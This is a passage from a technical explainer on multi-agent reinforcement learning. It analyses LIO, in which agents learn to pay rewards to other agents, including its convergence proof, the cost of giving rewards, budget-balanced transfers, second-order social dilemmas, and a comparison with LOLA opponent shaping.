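| 11 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
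| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the right-hand column, cooperation falls to 0.20, stays there for one iteration while the gap is exactly 1, and rises only from iteration 7. Cooperation falls at first because the giver's payments start at zero, and the recipient keeps learning to defect while they are still too small.

A real LIO agent may start in a better position, because an output unit whose input is near zero outputs half the maximum payment, or 1.5 for either action in this game. The payment for defecting can then fall, and $p$ follows the middle column even though no payment is ever negative.

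Slower learning by the recipient does not prevent the drop in $p$. If $a$ is 0.05, $p$ drifts down half as fast, but the payments also grow half as fast because the giver's gradient contains $a$. With $e_D$ at zero, $p$ still falls to about 0.23 but takes roughly twice as long.

### How far Proposition 1 reaches

Yang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The proof is essentially the run above. The gap between the payments grows by a fixed amount per iteration, so it eventually passes 1, after which each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. For example, with payments of 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, an agent facing a cooperator gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, and an agent facing a defector gets -1 if it cooperates and -2 if it defects.

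A lower limit on $e_D$ delays this but doesn't prevent it, because $e_C$ rises past 1 on its own. An upper limit on payments matters more, because it has to exceed the 1 that a player gives up by cooperating. LIO's limit of 3 is high enough for these payoffs, but multiplying them all by 4 would raise that loss to 4. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's cooperation deteriorated when they rescaled the game.

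The proof also assumes exact gradients. The recipient adjusts $p$ by a formula that works even at $p = 0$. An agent that learns from experience would never cooperate at that point, so it would never receive a payment for cooperating. If the agents in the right-hand column had started at 0.2, their cooperation would fall to zero in iteration 3 and stay there through iteration 6. The formula would then raise it to 1 by iteration 16.

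This recovery depends on learning adjusting the probability directly. In a neural network policy, learning adjusts other numbers, which a function such as the sigmoid in the lever example turns into a probability. The sigmoid multiplies the recipient's parameter update by $p(1-p)$, and multiplies the effect of that update on $p$ by the same factor. Both factors also appear in the giver's gradient, so cooperation and the payments almost stop changing when $p$ is near zero. With small steps and $e_D$ at zero, an agent that starts at 0.5 follows nearly the same path as before, but more slowly. If it starts at 0.2, its cooperation falls towards zero, while the payment for cooperating rises slowly and stalls at about 0.55, short of the 1 needed for cooperation to recover. So even with perfect gradients, whether two such agents end up cooperating depends on where they start and how quickly the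 givers adjust their payments.

The proof leaves out the exploration floor used in LIO's experiments. It also leaves out memory, so its players, unlike those in the experiment, cannot base their behavior on what happened in the previous round.

### The learned version

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction in the memory-1 game, where a policy specifies what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents learned from sampled play with ordinary policy gradients for 60,000 episodes of five rounds each, the same number of rounds that LOLA had used in this game. Over 20 independent runs, pairs of LIO agents converged near the cooperative outcome, with a joint reward close to -2 per round, compared with -4 for mutual defection. Going by the scores in the LOLA paper, this matched LOLA with policy gradients and came close to LOLA with exact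 gradients.

Those agents could make payments of up to 3 and put zero weight on the cost of paying, so the experiment, like the proof, shows what happens when incentives are free.

The result has held up in at least one rerun with the same payoffs. Altmann and colleagues ran their own implementation of LIO 20 times, with much longer episodes of 150 rounds, and got high cooperation. The paper's public code, *Learning to Incentivize Others* by the GitHub user 011235813, has commands for training on Escape Room and Cleanup but not on the prisoner's dilemma.

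### One giver and one ordinary learner

Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with a plain policy-gradient agent, which learns from payments but cannot make any. The joint reward settled near -3, and they report that the pair converged on the LIO agent defecting and the other agent cooperating. The reward alone would not establish this, since the joint payoff per round is $-4 + p + q$ and two agents that each cooperate half the time also score -3.

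This result follows from the exact formulas. The recipient's update does not contain $q$, so its cooperation rises on the same schedule as in the worked run, even though its partner cooperates less and less. The LIO agent receives no payments, so its own cooperation falls by $a$ at each update, from 0.5 to zero in five iterations. In this game, an agent's payments can change its co-player's incentive to cooperate but not its own, so both agents have to make payments for both to cooperate.

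This outcome is also relevant to the experiment with two LIO agents. In a game with memory, players can cooperate through reciprocity, each because the other would otherwise retaliate. An agent that keeps cooperating with a steady defector is not reciprocating, so at least in the one-sided case, the incentives must be sustaining its cooperation.

Counting only the game's payoffs, the LIO agent exploits the recipient, getting 0 per round while the recipient gets -3, the worst payoff in the table. But the recipient's learning also counts the payments as reward, and no agent gives them up. Sun and colleagues note that agents in this setup create new value when they pay. A recipient that gets 3 for each cooperative move has a total reward of 0, and so does the LIO agent, although the game itself gives a pair at most -2 combined.

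If the LIO agent had to hand over the payment from its own reward, the outcome would depend on the amount:

| Payment per cooperative move | Giver's net payoff | Recipient's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -3 |
| 1 | -1 | -2 |
| 1.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| 2 | -2 | -1 |
| 3 | -3 | 0 |

If both players defect, each gets -2. If the recipient cooperates instead, the joint payoff rises by 1, and any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both players better off than mutual defection would. A smaller payment leaves the recipient worse off, and a larger one leaves the giver worse off.

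The free-payment formula doesn't keep the payment in that range. In the worked run with $e_D$ at zero, the payment passes 2 in iteration 12, when the recipient cooperates only about 60% of the time, and reaches the maximum of 3 in iteration 16. A giver that actually paid 3 would end up at -3, worse off than if it had never learned to pay, while the agent it seemed to exploit would get 0.

Trained agents can also err in the other direction. In the Escape Room with fixed roles, Yang and colleagues found that the paid agent averaged less than the zero it would have got by staying put. Their explanation is that payments need to exceed the cost of pulling the lever only early on. Once the recipient has a strong habit of pulling and explores less, it may not go back to staying put even when the payment no longer covers its loss. Under the exact formula, the recipient would drift steadily back to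 defection as soon as the gap fell below 1, but an agent that learns from samples drifts back only to the extent that it still tries defecting. Yang and colleagues list the misuse of incentive functions to exploit others as an open problem.

### When both agents really pay

When two LIO agents both cooperate and pay each other the same amount, real payments cancel out and each agent still nets -1. The cost of paying matters during learning, because each agent would rather receive payments than make them.

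Sun and colleagues worked out what follows if each agent's payments come out of its own reward. They kept the stateless game and assumed that the two agents start with the same probabilities and payments. With the payoffs used here, their update for the payment for cooperating is

$$e_C \leftarrow e_C + b\,(2a - \hat p)$$

The term $2a$ is the old benefit, the extra cooperation that one more unit of payment brings at the next update. The term $\hat p$ is the new cost, because the giver pays the extra unit whenever the recipient cooperates. When cooperation is rare, the extra unit costs almost nothing, so the giver raises the payment. When cooperation is nearly certain, the extra unit costs about 1 per round but brings a benefit of only $2a$.

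Their Theorem 2 follows from this. Lasting mutual cooperation is guaranteed if $a(R-S) \geq 1$, and otherwise the probability of cooperating does not converge to 1. Here $R - S$ is 2, so $a$ must be at least 0.5. A learner with $a = 0.5$ is very fast, since a single update without payments would take it from cooperating half the time to never cooperating. In Sun and colleagues' simulations with these payoffs, cooperation held at $a = 0.5$, with the payment settling at 2.5, and at $a = 0.6$ the payment climbed to its maximum of 3. At $a = 0.4$, payments and cooperation rose and fell in a cycle.

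In the worked run, $a$ is 0.1. Under Sun and colleagues' update, cooperation first drops to zero. It then swings between roughly 0 and 0.4 in cycles of about 20 iterations, as the agents raise payments when cooperation is scarce and cut them when it becomes common. The same two agents reach full cooperation under Proposition 1, but they never do once they have to pay.

The condition is this strict partly because the giver counts only one update's effect when it values a payment. A recipient that becomes more cooperative stays so for a while, and a giver that counted those later rounds would find paying more worthwhile. However, a higher payment also makes the recipient cooperate more often, so the giver has to pay more often. Sun and colleagues' update leaves out this cost, and including it would make the condition even stricter.

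Agents can also settle on cooperating only some of the time. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, with slightly different payoffs and unequal starting payments, the probability of cooperating stayed at a fixed value below 1 after about 300 steps. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports something similar for a method called LASE, in which each agent gives away a fraction of its own reward and loses what it gives. Two LASE agents in a memory-1 prisoner's dilemma ended up cooperating with a probability of about 0.93 across five random seeds. Their dilemma was milder, since cooperating cost 0.2 and gave the other player 1.2. LASE sets the fraction by how much better the co-player's action was for the giver than the giver expected, so the gifts shrink as cooperation becomes expected, which is probably why the agents don't always cooperate.

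## What do the rewards cost the giver, and what keeps them in check?

The LIO agents in the prisoner's dilemma could pay up to 3 per move at no cost to themselves. LIO's general objective does charge for payments. It subtracts $\alpha L$, where $L$ adds up what the giver paid in the first episode and discounts later payments:

$$L(\eta^i, \tau^i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} \left| r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t) \right|$$

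Yang and colleagues use absolute values so that the cost has the same units as extrinsic reward. The giver's objective therefore falls by the full amount given when the weight $\alpha$ is 1, and giving rewards carries no penalty when $\alpha$ is 0.

The cost of giving rewards counts only in the incentive function's objective, because the policy does not choose the payments. If a payment of 2 were also deducted from the return used to train A1's policy, the learning rule would credit the door with 8 instead of 10. Yang and colleagues deduct payments from the policy's return in their comparison agents that have a give-reward action, because those agents' policies choose the payments.

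The drawback of this separation is that LIO's policy learns only from extrinsic rewards and rewards received from other agents, so its learning doesn't account for the rewards the agent gives. If a harvester has to give its partner larger rewards to keep the river clean, that doesn't push the harvester's own policy toward cleaning.

### Why alpha is hard to set

Yang and colleagues report that results are sensitive to $\alpha$. The cost gradient begins to shrink rewards at the start of training, before the recipient has had time to respond to them. If $\alpha$ is too large, the incentive function ends up giving no rewards. If $\alpha$ is zero, the giver may offer rewards that serve no purpose.

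The lever example from earlier shows why a good value is hard to find. Each time A2 pulls, one more unit of payment would have added $\alpha$ to A1's cost. It would also have raised A1's expected return in the next episode, by an amount that depends on how often A2 already pulls. With a payment of 2 and a recipient learning rate of 0.25, the gains are:

| A2's probability of pulling | Gain to A1 from one more unit of payment |
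|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 |

A1 increases the reward it gives A2 only while the gain exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, A1 would reduce the reward if A2 hardly ever pulled, increase it once A2 pulled fairly often, and reduce it again once A2 pulled almost every time. The second cut saves A1 reward, but the first prevents A2 from learning to pull.

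The gain is also proportional to the recipient's learning rate. The recipients in Escape Room used a rate of 0.0001, which would reduce the largest gain in the table to about 0.0001. A neural network's real gain is larger because its many parameters all move at once, but the small learning rate may explain why Yang and colleagues found that values as small as 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well.

They used different settings in each game:

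| Game | Maximum payment | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 |
| Escape Room | 2 | 1.0, with a separate optimizer for the cost |
| Cleanup | 2 | 0.0001 |

In Escape Room, the cost has less influence on the incentive function than its coefficient suggests. The cost has its own Adam optimizer, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the cost by a constant makes almost no difference. The learning rate does matter, and it was 0.0001 for the cost and 0.001 for the rest of the objective. The cost could therefore move the incentive function only about a tenth as fast as the expected benefit could.

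In Cleanup, giving rewards barely lowered the giver's objective. A harvester that gave the maximum of 2 at each of the 50 steps would hand over about 79 units of discounted reward, but its objective would fall by only 0.008, less than a hundredth of the reward for one apple. Yang and colleagues leave open how an agent could adapt the cost of giving during training so that it doesn't eliminate the rewards before their effect is measurable.

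### The bill that the gradient leaves out

LIO measures the benefit of a payment in the new episode, after the recipient's update, but it measures the cost in the old one. Yang and colleagues do not discuss the consequence, which follows from their equations. Let $C$ be the giver's expected bill when the recipients play with their updated policies. The incentive parameters affect $C$ directly, by setting the price of each action, and indirectly, by changing how often recipients take the actions that earn payment:

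$$\frac{dC}{d\eta^i} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \eta^i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} C$$

The recipients' actions in the old episode are already fixed, so the gradient of $L$ accounts for the size of each reward but has no term corresponding to the sum on the right. If a reward succeeds, more recipients earn it, and the giver's gradient does not account for the resulting increase in the total given.

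The omitted cost is small in the lever example. One more unit of payment raises A2's probability of pulling by about 0.024, which brings A1 an expected 0.24 at the door. But A1 also pays 2 for each extra pull, or about 0.05 on average. In LIO's calculation, an extra pull is worth 10 to A1, but it is worth 8 after the payment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the omission can reverse the direction of learning. An extra cooperative move is worth 2 to the giver. With the full bill and $\alpha = 1$, the update for the payment for cooperating becomes

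$$e_C \leftarrow e_C + b\,\big[a\,(2 - e_C + e_D) - \hat p\,\big]$$

Once the gap between the two payments exceeds 2, each extra cooperative move costs the giver more than it brings, and the payment falls however fast the recipient learns. If the update counted $\hat p$ as a cost but ignored the increase in $\hat p$ that the payment causes, lasting cooperation would require $a \geq 0.5$, because the benefit of $2a$ has to cover a cost of about 1 near full cooperation. Counting both requires $a \geq 1$, because with a payment of 1 the benefit term shrinks from $2a$ to $a$ and must still cover that cost. At $a = 1$, one update without payments would turn a certain cooperator into a certain defector.

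A giver could include the missing term by subtracting the rewards it gives in the new episode from its extrinsic return before computing the loss. The term grows with the size of the reward, so it would restrain large rewards and hardly affect small ones early in training. The gradient would still be inexact, because LIO credits a reward only with the change in behavior from one update. This undervalues rewards, which partly offsets the error from leaving out the term.

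### Caps and the scale of rewards

The cap $R_{\max}$ limits the reward one giver can give one recipient in a single step, but not the total. Over a full episode, a giver can give each recipient up to 15 in the prisoner's dilemma, 10 in Escape Room and 100 in Cleanup, before discounting, and rewards from several givers add up.

A budget instead limits the total an agent can give. *MEDIATE* (2024) describes two versions for agents that give rewards as an action: a fixed allowance for each episode, and an allowance that rewards from the environment top up. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still uses the fixed allowance, and an agent's gifts have no effect once it has spent that allowance. An agent with a fixed allowance has no reason to save any of it for after the episode.

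Caps, budgets and $\alpha$ are in the units of the game's rewards, so their values stop being suitable when the rewards change. Altmann and colleagues make the same point about MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For MATE to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the token must be worth at least the larger of $P - S$ and $(T-R)/3$. This minimum is 1 with the payoffs used here, and it grows in proportion to the payoffs.

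Their own method, DRIVE, has no such number. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which the first agent adds to its reward and the neighbor subtracts from its own. Suppose one player defects and gets 0 against a steady cooperator that averages -3. If only the defector sends its reward, the reply is -3, so the defector ends up with -3 and the cooperator with 0. This swaps their payoffs, and cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change this. Altmann and colleagues say that DRIVE changes which action gives the highest reward but does not guarantee that learning converges on it.

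### Transfers that conserve reward

In LIO, the recipient's gain is separate from the giver's loss, and far larger when $\alpha$ is small. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, object that the agents "manifest extra reward" without any account of where it comes from. They ask for budget balance, meaning that payments neither create nor destroy reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* adds that payments that break this rule change, to some extent, the game the agents were supposed to solve.

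D3C achieves budget balance by having agents share rewards in proportions. Agent $i$ controls a list of weights $A_{i1}, \dots, A_{in}$, none of them negative, which add up to 1. Agent $j$ then learns from

$$\tilde r_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\, r_i$$

If the winner in ER(2,1) keeps 0.8 of its reward and gives 0.2 to the lever-puller, which shares nothing, the effect is the same as giving the lever-puller a reward of 2 and subtracting 2 from the winner's own. The amounts scale with the game's rewards, so nobody needs to choose a cap.

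Gemp and colleagues do not differentiate through the others' updates. In their reinforcement learning version, each agent changes its weights slightly at random, keeps the change for several training steps, and moves away from it if its return has fallen. In five-player Cleanup, this raised both the group's total and individual rewards above those of ordinary learners.

Sharing rewards by proportion also has problems. An agent can share negative rewards too, so an agent that pulls the lever could shift part of its -1 onto another agent. Gemp and colleagues describe this as stealing and note that the other agent can't refuse. LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest*, sets new weights at every step, so an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup gets nothing from a harvester that doesn't eat an apple at that step.

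DRIVE balances the budget with two agents but not always with more. For example, if one defector faces two cooperators whose averages are both 2 below the defector's reward, the defector loses 2 and each cooperator gains 2, so the exchange creates 2 units of reward.

Gemp and colleagues guarantee budget balance, but not the best total outcome, voluntary participation or behavior that is in each participant's own interest. They cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem from economics, which shows that no mechanism can always provide all four.

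### When each giver would rather that another pay

If rewarding others reduces an agent's own return and several agents benefit from those rewards, each would rather leave the giving to the others. This problem doesn't arise in most of LIO's tests because only one agent has a reason to give rewards. ER(2,1) and ER(3,2) have one winner, and Cleanup has two agents. But ER(5,3) has two winners and three lever-pullers. If one winner gives each puller slightly more than 1, it keeps just under 7, while the other winner keeps 10.

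*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this the second-order social dilemma and analyzes it in a game with ten agents. A contributor gives up 1 to add 3 to a pool, which all participants share equally. A defector takes its share without contributing. An agent can also stay out and receive a fixed reward of 1. If all ten take part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of the 3 it adds, so it loses 0.7 by contributing. Simulated policy gradient learners moved from contributing to defecting, then to staying out, then back to contributing.

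Dong and colleagues then added punishers, which contribute and also pay to fine defectors. The fines make defecting less attractive, but a contributor that leaves the fining to others saves the expense. If $k = 0.35$ is the cost of punishing, $n$ the number of agents and $\theta^{j,D}$ agent $j$'s probability of defecting, the slope of an agent's expected reward towards punishing, minus its slope towards contributing without punishing, is

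$$-\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \theta^{j,D}$$

Punishing never increases the punisher's own payoff, so while anybody defects, agents learn to stop punishing. Once there are no punishers, defecting becomes more rewarding again. No starting point in the simulations led to lasting cooperation. Cooperation could last if punishers also punished contributors who didn't punish, but somebody would have to design and impose that rule.

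Dong and colleagues also considered an agent that accounts for how its fines change the others' next update, as a LIO agent does with payments. Unlike LIO, their formula includes the cost of the agent's fines after that update. They find that the direction of the gradient depends on the others' learning rate. With their values, fining a co-player that still defects half the time after its update is worthwhile only if the learning rate exceeds about 0.29. Without fines, a co-player learning at that rate would cut its probability of contributing by 0.2 in a single update. A successful fine reduces the later cost that LIO leaves out, because fewer defectors remain to be fined, whereas a successful reward increases it by leaving more cooperators to pay.

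### Homophily as a remedy

Dong and colleagues' remedy is homophily, the human tendency to associate with similar people. They push agents that behave alike in the game to give alike as well. In the ten-agent game, contributors and punishers both contribute, so the less common of the two types switches to the more common one with probability $\lambda = 0.2$. This adds a term to the difference above:

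$$2\lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}(\theta^{j,P}-\theta^{j,C})\Big)\min(\theta^{i,C}, \theta^{i,P})$$

Suppose every agent punishes ($P$) with probability 0.6, contributes without punishing ($C$) with probability 0.2, and defects with probability 0.2. Punishing lowers an agent's slope by 0.063 and homophily raises it by 0.08, so punishing becomes more common. If agents that contribute without punishing were the majority, homophily would instead reduce punishing and speed up the collapse of cooperation. Cooperation therefore lasts only from some starting points, whose share rises with $\lambda$ and levels off at about 40%.

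In games such as Cleanup, each agent had one network for choosing its moves and another for choosing its incentives, which could be positive, negative or zero for each co-player. Both networks learned by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, rather than by LIO's gradient. Giving an incentive reduced the giver's own reward by a tenth of the incentive's size. A larger deduction would have discouraged agents from giving at all, and with a smaller one incentives proliferated. An algorithm grouped agents by how much they had recently harvested and cleaned, and an extra loss pushed each agent to copy the incentives given by others in its group.

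Experiments compared the homophily method with LIO and other methods on Cleanup with 3, 5 and 10 agents and on Harvest with 10, using five random seeds. LIO learned to cooperate within 2 million steps with three agents but was less effective with more. The homophily method learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. In one five-agent run, some agents began rewarding the cleaners after 2 million steps while others gave no rewards and still benefited from the apples, and the group's return fluctuated. After 3.9 million steps, three agents harvested and gave rewards while two cleaned. Without the homophily loss, the method did worse than every comparison method in Cleanup with 5 and 10 agents.

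This supports the second-order explanation for their own method more than for LIO. The maps with more agents were also larger, and apples grew back at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.3, so LIO's decline may have had other causes.

Dong and colleagues ran LIO with the cost coefficient $\alpha$ raised to 0.1, a thousand times the value Yang and colleagues used in Cleanup. In three-agent Cleanup, LIO then did worse than Dong and colleagues' own method without homophily. They blame LIO's larger range of possible rewards, but LIO had the same range when it learned to cooperate in that setting, so the higher cost is at least as likely a reason.

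One advantage of rewarding other agents is that it doesn't require changing any agent's objective. Homophily lacks this advantage because it adds a loss that makes each agent imitate its peers, even when free-riding would earn it more reward. A self-interested owner could leave this loss out.

### Payments as a means of exploitation

A cost term protects the giver's reward but not the recipient's. To address the risk that agents misuse incentive functions to exploit others, Yang and colleagues suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, where agents interfere with the process that determines their reward.

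Deducting the full payment from the giver's reward would not remove the risk to the recipient. A recipient that counts a payment as reward but cannot use it for anything has given up extrinsic reward for nothing. Even a payment of real value can be too small, as it was for the lever-puller that kept pulling after its payments no longer covered the loss.

Yang and colleagues also note that LIO's recipients cannot reject an incentive, and that a more capable agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the giver's behavior. In LIO, every incentive counts in full toward the recipient's return, so the cap on incentives also limits the loss that one giver can train a recipient to accept. That limit is 2 per step in Escape Room and Cleanup.

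## How does this differ from influencing a co-player through one's own actions?

An agent can also influence a co-player's learning without giving it rewards. If it cooperates only with partners that cooperated in the previous round, a partner's learning rule makes cooperation more likely. Choosing one's behavior with regard to how it changes another agent's learning is called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) derived a gradient for it, known as LOLA, three years before LIO.

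### LOLA's learning rule

Let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be two agents' expected returns, which depend on both agents' policy parameters, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. An ordinary policy gradient learner improves $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ and treats the other agent's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead improves the return it would get after the other agent's next learning step:

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \beta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

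Here $\beta$ is the other agent's learning rate. The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because the way agent 1 plays affects what agent 2 learns. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the objective with a simpler one:

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

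Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to $\theta^1$, but treat the last factor, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$, as a constant. With $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size, the result is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \Big[ \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \beta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second measures how changing agent 1's policy would affect agent 2's learning, weighted by how much agent 1 would benefit.

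In the memory-1 prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners with exact gradients averaged -1.98 per round over 50 training runs, close to mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06, and 81% of them played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When LOLA agents estimated gradients from sampled play, the figures were -1.17 and 66%. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the tit-for-tat result as applying to tabular policies, which store a separate number for each situation. Foerster and colleagues also trained neural networks on the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is the other agent's color. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless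 of color.

The second term produces the cooperation. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) tested a variant called LookAhead in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. A LookAhead agent anticipates the other agent's learning step but does not differentiate through it. These agents mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperation in place of payment

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, a LOLA agent can influence its co-player by making its own cooperation depend on the co-player's last action, instead of by making payments. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $p$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $x$ if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round and with probability $y$ if agent 2 defected. Averaged over a long game, the slope of agent 2's payoff with respect to $p$ is $2(x-y) - 1$. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate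 if $x - y$ exceeds one half, just as a LIO recipient does if its payment for cooperating exceeds its payment for defecting by more than 1.

With $a$ as agent 2's step size, LOLA's update for $x$ is

$$x \leftarrow x + \delta\big[\,2a\,(2 - x + y) - p\,\big]$$

The term $-p$ is the reward agent 1 loses directly, since it gives up 1 each time it cooperates. The other term is the gain from teaching agent 2 to cooperate. If $a$ is 0.1 and $x$ equals $y$, agent 1 raises $x$ whenever $p$ is below 0.4. It always lowers $y$, because cooperating after a defection reduces its reward and also teaches agent 2 to defect. The gap between $x$ and $y$ therefore widens, and agent 1 comes to reciprocate.

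If the players had no memory, $x$ and $y$ would have to be equal. The slope of agent 2's payoff would then be -1 whatever agent 1 did, so LOLA's second term would be zero and both agents would learn to defect. LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in that game because a payment can depend on the recipient's current action even when the policies have no memory.

The two channels also divide the gains differently. When one LOLA agent with exact gradients trained against an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged -1.28 per round and the ordinary learner -1.54, both better than the -2 of mutual defection. The LOLA agent has to cooperate to get cooperation, whereas the LIO agent in the same kind of pairing could defect while its partner cooperated, because its payments cost it nothing.

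Keeping the incentive function separate from the policy makes the giver's assumption about its co-player more accurate. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because neither is an ordinary learner. In a pair of LIO agents, each policy does take an ordinary policy gradient step, because shaping happens only in the incentive functions. The assumption is then correct for the policies, although neither giver accounts for changes in the other's incentive function.

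### The mixed derivative

Foerster and colleagues treat $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ as a constant, but it depends on $\theta^1$. Differentiating it as well would add the term $(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)\,\Delta\theta^2$ to the gradient, with the matrix transposed if needed. In the example above, this term changes the cost of cooperating from $p$ to $p + \Delta p$, because agent 1 will face agent 2's updated policy and have to reciprocate at the new rate. Foerster and colleagues left studying the term's effect to future work, and Letcher and colleagues later included it.

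Yang and colleagues distinguish LIO from LOLA on the grounds that LOLA disregards a term that is generally not zero, while the corresponding term in LIO, $\nabla_{\eta^i}\nabla_{\theta^j} J^i$, is zero. They say it is zero because the incentive parameters $\eta^i$ affect every agent except the giver.

That is true of the giver's extrinsic return, but the giver also pays a cost that depends on both the price and the recipient's behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, the giver's expected cost per round is $p\,e_C + (1-p)\,e_D$, whose mixed derivative with respect to $e_C$ and $p$ is 1. The term vanishes from LIO's objective only because LIO charges the cost on the old episode. If LIO charged it on the new episode, the objective would contain $\hat p$ instead of $p$, and the mixed derivative would be $-\alpha$.

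In the lever example, A2's probability of pulling rises from 0.1 to about 0.122 after a paid pull. One more unit of payment then costs A1 an expected 0.1 per episode at the old probability and 0.122 at the new one. LIO uses the old probability, as LOLA does when it drops the mixed term. The methods therefore differ less than they appear to, since LOLA omits the term from its gradient and LIO omits it from its objective. With $\alpha = 0$, as in LIO's prisoner's dilemma experiment, the term is zero whichever probability is used.

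The direct gradient of the giver's extrinsic return with respect to $\eta^i$ is zero only if recipients also do not react to incentives within an episode. In Escape Room, LIO agents observe the total incentives that others have received so far. If their policy networks use this information, an incentive can change behavior immediately, and the giver's extrinsic return then depends directly on $\eta^i$. LIO's gradient omits this direct dependence.

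### Before the update or after it

A LOLA agent changes its policy in anticipation of the other agent's learning step. Letcher and colleagues note a flaw in LOLA, which calculates how that step would respond to the LOLA agent's new parameters even though the other agent cannot observe them until the following step.

Letcher and colleagues built a game to show the harm LOLA can do. Two players on a tandem bicycle face in opposite directions and choose forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses, which they try to minimize, are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$, so each would rather pedal forwards, although the bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces cancel. Ordinary gradient learners settle where $x + y = 1$. Each LOLA agent pushes harder, expecting the other to give way. According to the paper's formula, LOLA agents with step sizes of 0.1 settle where $x + y = 4/3$. If the players push equally, each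 then has a loss of about 0.44, compared with 0 for ordinary learners. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant" and prove that LOLA agents in this game can only converge to outcomes that are worse for both.

A LIO giver waits for the recipient to update, works out how the last reward it gave should have differed, and applies the answer to the next one, so each correction comes one step late.

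Yang and colleagues isolated the benefit of waiting for a new episode by testing the one-episode version of LIO described earlier, in which the giver received less reward and gave larger incentives than necessary. They attribute the benefit to measuring the effects of incentives more accurately.

The lever example suggests why payments might become too large, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss. After a paid pull, the true slope of A1's return with respect to A2's parameter is about 1.07. The one-episode version reuses that pull with an importance weight of $0.122/0.1 = 1.22$, so the estimated slope is $1.22 \times 0.878 \times 10$, or about 10.7, which is ten times too high. The weight corrects for the change in A2's policy but not for using the same pull both to update A2 and to evaluate that update. A2 rarely pulls, so a new episode would usually contain no pull. Averaging over many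 episodes per update would reduce the error.

This experiment supports waiting for the recipient's update, but it doesn't show how much LOLA's performance depends on timing, because it compares only two versions of LIO.

### LOLA with a give-reward action

Yang and colleagues compared the methods in the Escape Room with fixed roles, where A1 also receives a penalty at every step if A2 does not pull the lever. A1's actions in this game cannot change A2's reward, so LOLA's second term would be zero. The researchers therefore gave the LOLA agent an extra action that gives A2 a fixed reward, and a reward of 2 worked best.

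LOLA found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs when paired with an ordinary policy gradient learner. A LIO giver with the same kind of partner converged quickly to a joint return near the maximum of 9. In the symmetric Escape Room, where either player can take either role, LOLA with give-reward actions sometimes succeeded, but its results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward is hard to use for shaping, and that LOLA lacks both a separate incentive function and the stability gained by evaluating incentives on a new episode.

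The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the cost of paying is another candidate. LOLA's policy bears the full cost of each payment, whereas the cost had much less influence on LIO's incentive function. Suppose that in the one-step example A1 pays 2 for a pull with probability $g$. Its expected return is $p(10 - 2g)$, and LOLA raises $g$ only if

$$a\,(10 - 2g) > p$$

At the start, with $g = 0$ and $p = 0.1$, A2's step size $a$ only has to exceed 0.01. Once A2 pulls 90% of the time and A1 always pays, $a$ has to exceed about 0.11, or A1 will start to cut its payments. Sun and colleagues found the same obstacle for LIO agents whose payments are deducted from their own reward. A fairer test would apply the same charge to both methods.

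### Influence through reputation

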